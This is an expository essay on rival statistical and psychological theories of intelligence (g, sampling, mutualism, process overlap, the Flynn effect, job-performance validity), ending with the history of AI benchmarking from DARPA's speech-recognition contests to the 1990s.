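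Everything calculated from the table must then also match. The tetrad differences are zero, and the first principal component accounts for 57 per cent of the variance. Spearman's correction gives the same answer too. If vocabulary and arithmetic form one group, and blocks and digits the other, the four correlations between the groups average about 0.41. The correlations within the groups are 0.56 and 0.30, and 0.41 ÷ √(0.56 × 0.30) is 1. Spearman would have concluded that both groups measured a single common function, but only about 280 of the 10,000 bonds are used in all four tests, and with a few more tests almost none would be common to all of them.

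Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that Thomson had merely cut general intelligence into pieces. Any bond can contribute to any test, so each is already a small piece of general ability. Chance alone does not produce the pattern, because Thomson had to assume that each test uses a fixed share of the bonds, and those shares determine the correlations just as Spearman's loadings do. The algebra supports Tredoux on this point. If we add up all 10,000 of a person's bonds, the total behaves exactly like g, correlating 0.8 with vocabulary, 0.7 with arithmetic, and so on.

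But a total can summarise a person's bonds without being a single cause of their scores. Two people could have the same total but share hardly any strong bonds, and damage to one bond would affect only the tests that use it. *Measuring mental capacity* describes the two models as statistically indistinguishable, though they imply radically different accounts of how the brain works. Thomson called factors "fictitious tests" that stand for certain aspects of the mind.

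Thomson's model has trouble with some facts beyond the correlation table. van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), list three objections from the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck:

- Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although a narrow test should use few bonds.
- Scanning a picture and scanning one's memory seem unrelated but correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly.
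- Brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, whereas damage to widely shared bonds should weaken many.

If bonds formed clusters, specific damage would be possible, but tests that drew on the same cluster would then correlate more than the simple formula allows. Tredoux adds that Thomson never explained how a mind would divide a problem among thousands of independent bonds and put the partial answers back together. The steps of a hard problem usually depend on one another. Tredoux's objection is fair if the model is meant to describe thinking, though Spearman's equation doesn't describe the steps of thinking either.

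*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests a way to distinguish Spearman's one-factor model from Thomson's without relying on correlations. If one factor underlies four tests, everyone's expected scores should lie on a single line in four-dimensional space, with noise scattering the actual scores around it. Thomson's model does not confine expected scores to a line, because it has far more bonds than tests. This method works only if the part of each score that is specific to one test is noise. If those parts reflect real abilities, as Spearman believed, they move a person's expected scores off the line in his model too.

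### Several factors instead of one

In his later work, Thurstone allowed for any number of common factors and let the data determine how many were necessary. Suppose two verbal tests correlate 0.58, two number tests also correlate 0.58, and each verbal test correlates 0.40 with each number test. One factor does not fit, since 0.58 × 0.58 is much larger than 0.40 × 0.40. Two factors do, and here are two sets of loadings that work:

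| Test | General | Verbal minus numerical | Verbal | Numerical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Reading | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Sums | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Number series | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.28 | 0.71 |

When two factors are independent, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on the first factor plus the product of their loadings on the second. The general factor and the contrast give a correlation of 0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.58 between vocabulary and reading, and 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.40 between vocabulary and sums. The verbal and numerical factors give the same correlations, since 0.71 × 0.71 + 0.28 × 0.28 ≈ 0.58 and 2 × 0.71 × 0.28 ≈ 0.40. So from the same correlations, one psychologist can report a strong general ability and a smaller difference between verbal and numerical people, while another can report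 two separate abilities and no general one.

Thurstone explained this geometrically by treating each test as an arrow from a common starting point, with its two loadings as coordinates. The correlation between two tests depends only on the lengths of their arrows and the angle between them. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes every loading but not the arrows, so the fit to the data stays the same. Thurstone compared the choice of axes to choosing how to split a single movement into components. He thought researchers may use more than one factor if it suits them, even when one is enough.

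Researchers therefore need some other reason to prefer one set of axes. Thurstone came to favour "simple structure", in which each test has high loadings on few factors and loadings near zero on the rest. In our example, we could get this by running one axis through the verbal tests and another through the number tests. The angle between these axes is about 46 degrees, so the two factors correlate at 0.69. Because the factors correlate, a researcher can treat them like tests and extract a more general factor. *Factorial Studies of Intelligence* (Thurstone and Thurstone, 1941) includes a section on a possible "second-order general factor" of this kind. A general factor can thus reappear at a higher level even when the method starts with separate abilities.

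Thurstone also objected to how researchers used tetrad differences, which he said rarely vanish unless someone chooses the tests carefully or throws out those that don't fit. Researchers can easily assemble several sets of tests that each have a single common factor, but a mix of a few tests from each set needs more than one factor. To decide which of the original factors is g, Spearman proposed using a set of perceptual tests as the reference. Thurstone replied that there might be psychological reasons for that choice but no statistical ones, since researchers could equally well start with verbal or arithmetical ability.

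Because mental tests all correlate positively, a researcher can always describe them so that one factor stands out. Thurstone conceded this to Spearman and was willing to call the factor intelligence, but he objected that its exact definition varied from one set of tests to another. Later researchers could test this objection by comparing the general factors from different sets.

### Abilities that help one another grow

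Van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities become correlated because they help one another develop, a theory called mutualism. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child learn better strategies, which let the child use memory more efficiently. The mathematics comes from ecology, where similar equations describe species that benefit from one another.

Let xᵢ be a child's level on mental process i. Its rate of growth is

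aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢxᵢ(ΣMᵢⱼxⱼ)/Kᵢ.

In the first term, aᵢ sets the speed of growth, and Kᵢ is the level at which the process would stop growing on its own. This limit might reflect the size or speed of the part of the brain involved. The second term adds up the help from the child's other processes, where Mᵢⱼ is how much process j helps process i. Growth stops when xᵢ reaches Kᵢ + ΣMᵢⱼxⱼ, the process's own limit plus the help it receives.

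With just two processes, memory and strategy, that each have a limit of 3 and help each other with a strength of 0.25, both settle at 4, because 3 + 0.25 × 4 = 4. For a child with a memory limit of 3.5 and everything else unchanged, memory settles at about 4.53 and strategy at about 4.13, so an advantage only in memory makes the child better at both. If the two limits vary independently and by the same amount from child to child, the final levels correlate at 0.47.

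Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes each. The processes were uncorrelated when they did not help one another. When each process helped every other with a strength of 0.05, the correlations were close to 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well, even though the researchers had drawn every limit independently. The correlations remained positive overall even when about a fifth of the influences were harmful. In another simulation, processes helped others in their own group more than those outside it. This produced four correlated group factors with a general factor above them, much like the structure of real test data.

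In the mutualism model, people can reach the same overall level in different ways. One person might have had an unusually high limit for memory, another might have had one for language, and a third might have had no low limits. Van der Maas and colleagues therefore expect researchers to find no single biological quantity that corresponds to g.

In the model, a child's early scores depend heavily on where each process starts and how fast it grows, but the final levels depend on neither. Early scores should therefore predict later ones poorly. In 1949, the psychologist Nancy Bayley found essentially no correlation between test scores in the first three years of life and scores at 18, while scores from age 11 onwards predicted those at 18 well. However, tests for infants necessarily contain different tasks, so a change in what the tests measure may explain part of the result.

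If mutual help creates the correlations, one might also expect the general factor to strengthen as children grow. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tests this prediction with data from 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The strength of the general factor rose only slightly up to about age 10, and much or all of the rise seemed to come from differences in the number of subtests at different ages. This result did not confirm mutualism, though the paper notes important limitations. It is stronger evidence against the idea that abilities become linked mainly during the school years than against the idea that they become linked before age two and a half.

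### When one weak process holds everything back

In 2016 Kristóf Kovács and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory. Like Thomson, they explain correlations between tests by the processes the tests share, but they do not treat all processes as equally likely to be involved. A few executive processes, such as controlling attention and holding information in mind, matter for many different tests, while verbal or spatial processes matter only for tests of their own kind. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), a paper on general factors in AI scores, places process overlap theory with Thomson's model and mutualism among the theories that accept g as a statistical summary but deny that it is a single mental capacity.

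Thomson's model and process overlap theory also combine processes differently. In Thomson's model, strength in one bond can make up for weakness in another, because the score is a sum. In process overlap theory, a person must succeed at every kind of process that an item requires, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose a spatial puzzle requires both attention and spatial skill. Someone with a 50 per cent chance of keeping track of the problem and a 90 per cent chance of managing the spatial step will solve it 45 per cent of the time. Perfect spatial skill would raise this only to 50 per cent. Weak attention would also limit the same person on verbal and numerical items, so scores on all three types of item would correlate.

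Process overlap theory predicts that tests should have higher loadings on g the more they demand of executive processes. This fits the strong relation between g and tests of reasoning with unfamiliar material. It can also explain why a narrow test has a high loading, if the test demands a lot of attention. The theory also predicts that correlations between tests should be higher among people of lower ability, because their executive processes often fail and limit every score, while people with fewer such failures differ mostly in their specific skills. That pattern would not support process overlap theory alone, because van der Maas and colleagues explain it differently.

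Kovács and Conway suppose that there are several executive processes and that different tests use different combinations of them, so no single process has to be involved in every test. If there were only one such process, Spearman's defenders would be right to say that executive capacity is g under another name.

### The case for a general cause

One argument for g is that it appears so consistently. Krakauer reports that researchers have found mostly positive correlations among test scores across different test batteries, populations and cultures, and that the first principal component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation. The psychologist John Carroll reviewed many earlier factor analyses and proposed a hierarchy with narrow skills at the bottom, broader abilities in the middle and g at the top. Researchers have reported evidence of a general factor even in mice. If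 g were a product of one culture's schooling or one publisher's questions, we would not expect to find it so widely.

Defenders of g can also answer Thurstone's complaint that g changes with the tests. Krakauer cites 2004 work by Wendy Johnson and colleagues, in which general factors from different test batteries correlated above 0.95, even though different teams had built the batteries to measure ostensibly different abilities. That correlation is between factors from which statistical methods have removed what is specific to particular tests, so people's actual scores on two batteries would agree less closely. It is still strong evidence that broad sets of tests rank people on g in nearly the same order whichever tests they contain, though Thurstone's complaint may hold for small or one-sided sets.

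Critics could reply that the batteries are not fully independent, because they draw on the common stock of tests that Lippmann pointed out. This overlap might make the agreement closer than it would otherwise be. It explains the positive manifold less convincingly, because tests of very different kinds correlate positively even before anyone selects them for it.

The general factor also predicts job performance, education and health. A single cause is the simplest explanation of a single dominant factor. Other explanations require either that thousands of bonds contribute to tests in fixed proportions or that most mental processes strengthen one another.

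The rival models all produce positive correlations and a large first component, as they were designed to do. They can also apply in any culture, as long as people everywhere have many mental processes that overlap or interact. In Thomson's model, the correlation between two tests depends only on the share of bonds each uses, not on whether they belong to the same battery. The general factors from two batteries should therefore correlate at 1, for the same reason that Spearman's correction gave 1 when we split the four tests into pairs. The basic mutualism simulation gives the same result because each process helps all the others equally. If abilities helped one another mainly within groups, batteries that covered different groups of abilities would agree less well.

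The fact that g predicts job performance does not show that people have a single general ability either. A total of many separate processes could also predict performance if the job used many of the same processes. The correlation above 0.95 shows that g is not an accident of one set of tests, but it does not show that g is a single ability. Borsboom and colleagues would want evidence beyond correlations between scores.

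Some of that evidence could come from biology. If one quantity causes g, researchers should eventually be able to find it. Candidates have included mental speed, working memory, brain size and the efficiency of nerve cells, but van der Maas and colleagues report that none has been generally accepted as the single cause. Tredoux gives the correlation between brain size and intelligence in adults as about 0.4, which means the two share about 16 per cent of their variation. That is enough to take seriously, but far too little to identify brain size with g. The search may still succeed, and a century without an accepted candidate is only modest evidence against a single cause.

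Experiments that change one ability could be more informative, because the theories imply different effects on the others. In Spearman's model, if a child's g rises by one standard deviation, vocabulary rises by 0.8 standard deviations, arithmetic by 0.7, blocks by 0.6 and digits by 0.5. Training that improves only the specific part of the digit test does not change the other three scores. In Thomson's model, strengthening some of the bonds behind the digit test also raises scores on any other test that uses those bonds. In the mutualism model, a lasting increase in a child's memory limit should gradually improve other abilities as the child develops. A school can use the total score to predict marks under any of the three models, but it needs to know which model is right if it wants to raise them.

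## What each definition of intelligence led psychologists to study

Psychologists who define intelligence as the general factor study why some people have more of it than others. Those who divide it into several abilities study how many there are and how each develops, and those who think intelligence tests are too narrow look for what the tests miss. Because these questions require different data, a psychologist who studies one may never collect the data needed to answer another.

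### The general factor

According to *What We Know about Intelligence from the Weight of Studies* (Haier, 2023), most researchers now define intelligence as a general mental ability, called g. To study it, they need to estimate each person's g and compare that estimate with a second measurement.

One such measurement is reaction time. Deary, Der and Ford (2001), in *Reaction Times and Intelligence Differences*, asked 900 Scots in their fifties to press a button as soon as a signal appeared. Scores on a mental test correlated −0.31 with reaction time when there was one possible signal and −0.49 when people had to choose among four, so higher scorers tended to be faster. Schools don't teach this task, so the correlation suggests that g reflects more than schooling. But it doesn't establish that mental speed causes g, because lapses of attention could both slow reactions and lower test scores.

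Twin studies estimate how much of the variation in g comes from genetic differences. Identical twins share virtually all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If scores correlate 0.80 between identical twins and 0.50 between fraternal twins, the simplest method doubles the gap and attributes 60 per cent of the variation to genes. This method assumes that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than fraternal twins' in ways that affect the scores. *The Heritability of General Cognitive Ability Increases Linearly from Childhood to Young Adulthood* (Haworth, Wright and colleagues, 2010) combined data on 11,000 pairs and estimated the genetic share at 41 per cent at age nine, 55 per cent at twelve and 66 per cent at seventeen.

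These percentages describe differences within a population under its present conditions, so they don't limit how far better conditions could raise everyone's score. They also separate genes from culture less cleanly than they seem to. Kan, Wicherts and colleagues found in *On the Nature and Nurture of Intelligence and Specific Cognitive Abilities* (2013) that in adults the most heritable tests tend to be those, like vocabulary, that depend most on culture. Their explanation is that people with a genetic advantage seek out or receive more stimulating surroundings, and so learn more words.

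Genome studies look for genetic differences associated with intelligence. Each difference has a tiny effect, so researchers need very large samples. If all mental tests measure the same factor, g, researchers can pool people who took different tests. Savage, Jansen and colleagues (2018) did this in *Genome-Wide Association Meta-Analysis in 269,867 Individuals* and found 205 regions of the genome associated with intelligence. Predictions that combined many genetic differences accounted for at most about 5 per cent of the variation in intelligence in new samples. A psychologist who thought the tests measured separate abilities would have had to analyse them separately, with far fewer people in each analysis.

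Rex Jung and Haier proposed the parieto-frontal integration theory in 2007 after reviewing 37 brain-imaging studies. It attributes differences in intelligence to a network that links the parietal lobes, which combine information from the senses, with frontal areas that try out solutions. Akbay thinks the theory could escape the circularity of intelligence testing because it draws on observations of the brain, although it takes its idea of intelligence from the tests. Haier reports that virtually all brain studies of intelligence use tests with high g loadings. These studies can therefore show what in the brain correlates with high scores on such tests, but they are unlikely to find the brain basis of an ability that the tests barely measure.

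Small samples are a further problem. Nuijten, van Assen and colleagues (2020), in *Effect sizes, power, and biases in intelligence research*, found that the median study in the field had 60 participants and that the typical chance of detecting a medium-sized effect was only slightly above 50%.

Psychologists could also judge a test by its loading on the general factor. Reasoning tests have high loadings, so Haier counts them among the best estimates of intelligence. This method refines Terman's rule of keeping questions whose results agree with the total score, and it has the same weakness.

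All this research depends on differences between people. If everyone could do something equally well, such as recognise a familiar face, their scores would not correlate with anything, and psychologists would not study it as part of intelligence. Akbay argues that they could instead have studied the abilities all humans share, compared them with those of other animals and looked for ways to improve problem-solving.

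### Several abilities

Thurstone wanted to know which abilities people have, so he needed several tests of each suspected ability, all taken by the same people. For *Primary Mental Abilities* (1938), he gave 56 tests to 240 students and identified abilities including word fluency, number, memory and spatial visualisation.

Raymond Cattell later distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning, from crystallized intelligence, which draws on acquired knowledge. Haier notes that fluid intelligence declines slowly with age while crystallized intelligence holds fairly steady. A psychologist with only a total score would see a modest decline but not that fluid intelligence accounted for most of it.

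Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data to build his hierarchy, which has narrow skills at the bottom, broad abilities above them and g at the top. In the late 1990s Kevin McGrew combined it with the work of Cattell and his student John Horn into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. Its broad abilities include fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge, visual processing and processing speed. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) calls it the most widely accepted theory of intelligence. Although the model carries both their names, Horn, unlike Carroll, denied that g existed.

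The model encouraged test-makers to report a profile of scores. The fifth edition of Wechsler's test for children, for example, gives separate scores for verbal comprehension, visual-spatial ability, fluid reasoning, working memory and processing speed. Two children with a total score of 100 may need different help if one reasons well but works slowly and the other does the reverse.

Profiles are less reliable than totals. Each score contains error, and subtracting one score from another removes what they share while keeping the error of both. If two scores each have a reliability of 0.90 and correlate 0.60, the reliability of their difference is (0.90 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60), or 0.75. If they correlate 0.80, it falls to 0.50, which means half of the variation in the differences is error. The positive correlations among tests, known as the positive manifold, therefore limit what can be learned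 from a profile, whatever their cause. The method also finds only abilities that the battery tests, so a battery without music tests cannot yield a musical factor.

### Wider definitions

Derek Paravicini has been blind from birth and cannot look after himself, but he can play a piano piece after hearing it once. Haier concludes that such people have an extraordinary specific ability but usually lack intelligence. Howard Gardner, who proposed seven separate intelligences in *Frames of Mind* (1983) and later added an eighth, treats people like Paravicini as evidence that musical intelligence is separate from the others. Gardner also drew on prodigies, on brain injuries that destroy one ability but spare the rest, and on the skills that different cultures value. He wanted to know what kinds of competence humans can have, and he could study that without test scores.

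The theory did poorly when other psychologists tested it. Visser, Ashton and Vernon (2006), in *Beyond g*, gave 200 adults two tests for each of the eight intelligences. Linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalist and interpersonal tests all had substantial loadings on g. Musical, bodily and intrapersonal tests were less closely related to g, but they depended partly on the senses, movement or personality. Gardner replied that the tests relied too much on language and logic, which may be true, but he has not supplied tests that show the independence he claims. Evidence from brain injuries doesn't show it either, because abilities that can fail separately may still correlate in healthy people, as they do in Carroll's hierarchy. Schools nevertheless adopted the theory enthusiastically. Ferrero, Vadillo and León (2021) reviewed studies of teaching based on it and found their quality too poor for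 a valid evaluation.

Robert Sternberg added creative and practical ability to the analytical ability that he thought ordinary tests measured. Measuring these required open-ended tasks, such as writing a caption for a cartoon, and problems from everyday life. In *The Rainbow Project* (2006), he and his collaborators found that school marks and the SAT, the American college entrance test, explained about 16 per cent of the variation in students' first-year college marks. Adding Sternberg's tests raised this to about 25 per cent. The improvement suggests that the new tests measured something useful, but it doesn't show that there are three intelligences. In 2003, Nathan Brody reanalysed results from an earlier version of the tests and found the three abilities closely related to one another and to g.

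Keith Stanovich kept the usual definition of intelligence and argued that it leaves out rational thinking, by which he meant holding beliefs that fit the evidence and choosing actions that serve one's goals. Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Failure of Cognitive Ability to Predict Myside and One-Sided Thinking Biases*, told American students about a vehicle that was unusually likely to kill people in other cars. About 78 per cent wanted to ban it from American roads when it was a German model, but only about 51 per cent thought Germany should ban it when it was a Ford. Students with high SAT scores were about as biased as the others. An IQ test could not have revealed this bias, because each student's answer is reasonable alone and the inconsistency appears only between groups.

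Intelligence and rationality overlap more on other tasks. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2016) built a long test of rational thinking for *The Rationality Quotient*, and total scores on the test correlated about 0.7 with cognitive ability. People who score well on one usually score well on the other, but IQ does not predict some errors well.

### Did intelligence rise?

In the 1980s James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, documented large rises in average IQ scores. The rises are easy to miss because publishers periodically reset the average to 100. They show up when people score higher on an old version of a test than on a new one, or when successive generations take the same test. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined data from 1909 to 2013 on almost four million people in 31 countries. Full-scale scores rose by 0.28 points a year, or almost 30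 points over the period. Fluid scores rose by 0.41 points a year and crystallized scores by 0.21.

If intelligence is what the tests test, as Boring proposed, it rose greatly between 1909 and 2013. By the norms of 2013, the average person of 1909 would have an IQ of roughly 70, which is about where psychologists begin to consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability. Young Dutch men had gained 20 points in 30 years on a test of abstract patterns, but Flynn saw no sign of the cultural flowering he expected from such a rise in intelligence. In 1987 he concluded, relying on the everyday concept of intelligence rather than Boring's definition, that the tests measured something only weakly connected with intelligence.

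Wechsler defined IQ as a person's standing among people of the same age, so the average IQ cannot rise even if everyone gets better at answering the questions.

If intelligence is several abilities, whether it has risen depends on the ability. Between 1987 and 2011, crystallized scores rose by only 0.04 points a year while fluid scores continued to climb. More recent studies have found knowledge scores rising, working memory falling and processing speed unchanged, according to Andrzejewski and colleagues. In their own sample of 1,392 Austrians, scores rose on every part of a test between 2005 and 2018. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024), however, reports falling fluid scores. We can't say whether people became more rational in Stanovich's sense, because nobody was testing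 for that in 1909.

Some of the rise may not reflect a gain in any ability. Pietschnig and Voracek cite evidence that people now guess more readily on difficult questions. *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues, 2004) examined five tests and found that gains in the abilities they were meant to measure could not account for all of the changes in scores, so people of equal ability from different generations could be expected to score differently on some parts. *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* (Fox and Mitchum, 2014) reached a similar conclusion about tests in which people continue a series of letters or words.

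### Whether the gains were in g

If intelligence is g, higher test scores show a rise in intelligence only if g itself rose. Some psychologists regard gains without a rise in g as "hollow". To check whether g rose, they often use Arthur Jensen's method of correlated vectors, which he developed to study score differences between ethnic groups. A researcher lists each test's g loading and its score gain, then correlates the two lists. If a rise in g were the only cause of the gains, the tests with the highest loadings should have gained most. *Is the Flynn effect on g?*, a meta-analysis by Jan te Nijenhuis and Henk van der Flier (2013), instead found a correlation of −0.38, based on 11 sets of results from 16,663 people.

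A negative correlation cannot show that g stayed the same, as an invented example makes clear. Suppose g rises by five points a decade, and people also get better at the specific parts of some tests:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Blocks | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading on g | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Gain from g (points) | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Specific gain (points) | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
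| Total gain (points) | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The loadings and the total gains correlate −0.94, although g produced 13 of the 19 points gained.

The method can also err in the other direction, indicating a difference in g when other factors are largely responsible. *Psychometric problems with the method of correlated vectors applied to item scores* (Wicherts, 2017) describes research in which this happened. Wicherts then applied the method to single questions. For one group he used answers to 60 abstract puzzles, and for the other he substituted answers to 60 questions about personality, or about anxiety and anger. The method still indicated that the difference between the groups was due to g. In *Analysing Group Differences in Intelligence Using the Psychometric Meta-Analytic Method*, te Nijenhuis and van den Hoek (2018) accused him of attacking a straw man and defended a version that pools many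 studies. Wicherts (2018) replied in *This (Method) Is (Not) Fine* that they had not addressed his main point. Pooling reduces chance error, but it would not help in the example above, where the figures contain no chance error.

Researchers disagree about which tests have the highest g loadings. Pietschnig and Voracek found larger score gains on tests less related to g, but they classed crystallized tests as high in g and fluid tests as low. Haier says fluid measures correlate so highly with g that researchers often treat the two as the same. On his view, the largest gains came on the tests closest to g.

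Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026) used a more direct method in *To g or Not to g?*. They followed 1,187 twins in Louisville, Kentucky, who took three successive versions of Wechsler's test for children between 1957 and 1999. They estimated that g rose by 3.1 points a decade, then checked whether this rise explained the gains on each of 11 subtests. The gains on eight subtests differed from what the rise in g implied. Coding, in which children match symbols against the clock, gained about 3.3 points a decade more than its loading on g implied, and vocabulary gained about 3.3 points less. The single-factor model fitted the data poorly, so even the estimated rise in g depends on a questionable assumption.

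Giangrande and colleagues reject the description of the gains as "hollow". Iodine deficiency and brain injury also affect some tests more than their g loadings would predict, and nobody dismisses the harm they do. Giangrande and colleagues also argue that g is a statistical summary and should not be equated with intelligence. A psychologist who does equate them will still want to know whether the gains were in g, but a school benefits either way if its pupils now reason better.

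### Predicting job performance

Defenders of IQ often point to its usefulness instead of arguing over definitions. For decades they cited *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998), which put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered the estimate to 0.31.

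They disagreed mainly about a statistical correction. Employers can observe the performance only of people they hired. If they hired only high scorers, the remaining scores lie close together, and the correlation is lower than it would be among all applicants. Suppose the correlation among employees is r, and the spread of scores among applicants is U times the spread among employees. The corrected correlation is

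rU ÷ √(1 + r²(U² − 1)).

With r at 0.30 and U at 1.5, this gives 0.43. But many researchers had tested current employees hired on other grounds, so hiring would have narrowed the range of scores very little. If U is 1.1, the corrected figure is only 0.33. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviewers had made large corrections to studies of this kind, and they recommended making no correction without good evidence about U.

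Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, disputed the reasoning behind that advice. Critics also complained that most of the new estimates are essentially uncorrected, and that the revision ignored how complex the jobs were. These objections are reasonable, because making no correction assumes that hiring did not narrow the scores, and the tests predict performance better in complex jobs. Sackett and colleagues still had good reason to reject a large correction where nobody had measured the narrowing.

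An employer who hires the top fifth of applicants on a test could expect them to perform about 0.7 standard deviations above the average applicant if the correlation is 0.51, and about 0.4 if it is 0.31. The test is useful in both cases, but the estimate of its usefulness fell by two fifths without anyone learning anything new about the mind. SIOP's *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance* points out that, under the revised figures, structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, may predict performance better than cognitive tests. Few people would conclude that interviews therefore measure intelligence better.

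### Gould's charge of reification

Gould's *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) accused psychologists of treating a statistical summary as a thing in the head and then ranking people by how much of it they had. He relied largely on Thurstone's argument that rotating the factors can make the general factor disappear. He also pointed out that tests would correlate positively whether people's advantages were inherited or came from their upbringing.

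Jensen replied in *The Debunking of Scientific Fossils and Straw Persons* (1982) that all sciences use unobservable constructs, and that he and his colleagues did not think of g as an object. Carroll objected in 1995 that Gould had misunderstood factor analysis and neglected later work. In real test data, a general factor usually reappears at a level above the rotated factors. Haier adds that no intelligence researcher ever claimed that a single score captures every aspect of intelligence.

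The replies answer Gould's claim that g is an artefact of the chosen method. They are less convincing as a defence of what psychologists had said. Akbay notes that Wechsler described intelligence as a kind of biological energy in 1941, but had decided by 1958 that the comparison was only a metaphor. He also cites Ned Block and Gerald Dworkin, who complained in 1974 that testers wanted to "have their cake and eat it too". When critics asked what intelligence was, testers could say it was whatever the tests measured, but they interpreted the scores as evidence of something real in the mind.

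Gould was right that correlations alone do not justify that interpretation, but it could still be true. Treating Thurstone's abilities or Gardner's intelligences as separate things in the head requires just as much evidence.

### What armies, schools and publishers wanted

Binet's career suggests how much practical demand can change a definition. In the 1890s he studied exceptional people, including chess players, one at a time and in detail. Akbay says the results showed how varied human abilities are and how little a simple ranking could capture. After Binet joined the committee on children who could not keep up at school, he produced a scale that ranked them.

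In the First World War, the American military had to sort a mass of recruits quickly, so psychologists gave each recruit a single score. In the Second, the Army Air Forces had to decide who should be a pilot, a navigator or a bombardier, so their psychologists gave each candidate about 20 tests and weighted the results differently for each job. Thurstone's idea of several abilities suited that task better than g did.

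Besides the practical demand for rankings, Akbay points to the founders' political beliefs, including that intelligence is largely inherited. In 1924 Terman defended mental tests because they had made psychology useful. Forty years later McNemar was still discussing the lack of a theory of the mental processes behind the scores, but the field carried on without one because the tests were useful enough. The main IQ tests have changed little in content over a century. Publishers had a commercial reason to keep them similar, since radically new questions would have made scores hard to compare with older ones.

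Practical demand explains less of the research on g. Schools and armies can use test scores to place pupils and recruits without knowing how the scores relate to reaction time or which genes affect them. The political dispute over heredity gave some researchers a motive for twin studies, but genome research on g grew after much of the practical demand had gone. Akbay reports that most American colleges have made entrance tests optional and that psychologists there no longer use IQ tests to rank people in the normal range. Many of the 269,867 people in Savage and colleagues' 2018 study came from UK Biobank, a British health study whose reasoning test had 13 questions and a two-minute limit. A large health study has little time for each test, much as Binet had little time before a child grew tired. Lack of time explains why the test was short, but the researchers could pool its scores with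 those from quite different tests because they defined intelligence as what all the tests have in common.

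## How a shared test score came to define progress in machine learning

Unlike early intelligence testers, who had tests before they agreed on a definition, early AI researchers had many theories of intelligence but no shared test. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, used 45 interviews and historical archives to trace how the field acquired one. After a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote programs that imitated human problem-solving, John McCarthy relied on formal logic, and Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many limited modules working together. Frank Rosenblatt built artificial neural networks, which are made of simple connected units loosely inspired by brain cells. Most groups demonstrated their approach on small puzzles that suited it, so the results could not show which approach was best.

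The defence agency DARPA paid for much of this work and required little in return. Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the results. According to a history that Koch and Peterson quote, the managers looked for signs of confidence or nervousness in researchers presenting at meetings. A language researcher interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) recalled that the measure of performance was "Oh my God it does that?"

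### The common task framework

In 1985, when money for AI was scarce, DARPA manager Allen Sears proposed awarding his small speech recognition budget through a competition. His colleague Charles Wayne ran the first one in 1987. The agency called the procedure the common task framework, and researchers later called it benchmarking.

DARPA asked teams to transcribe recorded speech and scored them by the share of words they transcribed correctly. The test used recordings the teams had not seen, because a program that merely stored its training transcripts would reproduce them perfectly and fail on any new sentence. The winner was to receive the grant, but every team had to explain its method.

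The metric was crude, and Koch and Peterson report that researchers knew it ignored meaning and grammar. If a speaker says "do not land here", the transcripts "do now land here" and "do not land hear" both get three words out of four right, although only the first error changes the instruction.

In a 1987 speech recognition contest, a team from Carnegie Mellon University entered a program built on hand-written rules. The company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which learns from examples how likely each sound is to follow another and which words the sounds probably belong to. BBN's program won narrowly. The statistical approach, which linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", won decisively the next year, when five more teams joined.

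The competition settled which approach transcribed more words, but not how people understand speech, which many linguists had hoped to explain. DARPA had replaced a question about the mind with one about prediction, and under the new definition researchers could improve a program without learning anything about language.

### Two decades of competing methods

Researchers soon ran such comparisons without DARPA. According to the machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the graduate student David Aha created the UCI repository, which let anyone download a collection of datasets. In 1993 researchers at Bell Labs released MNIST, the set of handwritten digits described earlier, and conferences began to hold their own competitions. The best score so far on a benchmark became known as the state of the art. Koch and Peterson say that reaching it eventually became necessary,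 though not sufficient, for publication at the main conferences.

Some of the researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* gave a more practical reason for the change. The field had once been so small that everyone knew everyone else. As it grew, people could no longer keep track of progress through their acquaintances, so they used shared scores instead.

For about twenty years, no single method dominated. Researchers worked on decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions; support vector machines, which look for the widest gap between two classes of examples; and several other methods, including neural networks. These methods were about equally accurate with the computers and data of the time, so researchers could choose among them for other reasons. Some wanted a program whose reasoning a person could follow, and others wanted mathematical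 guarantees about its errors.

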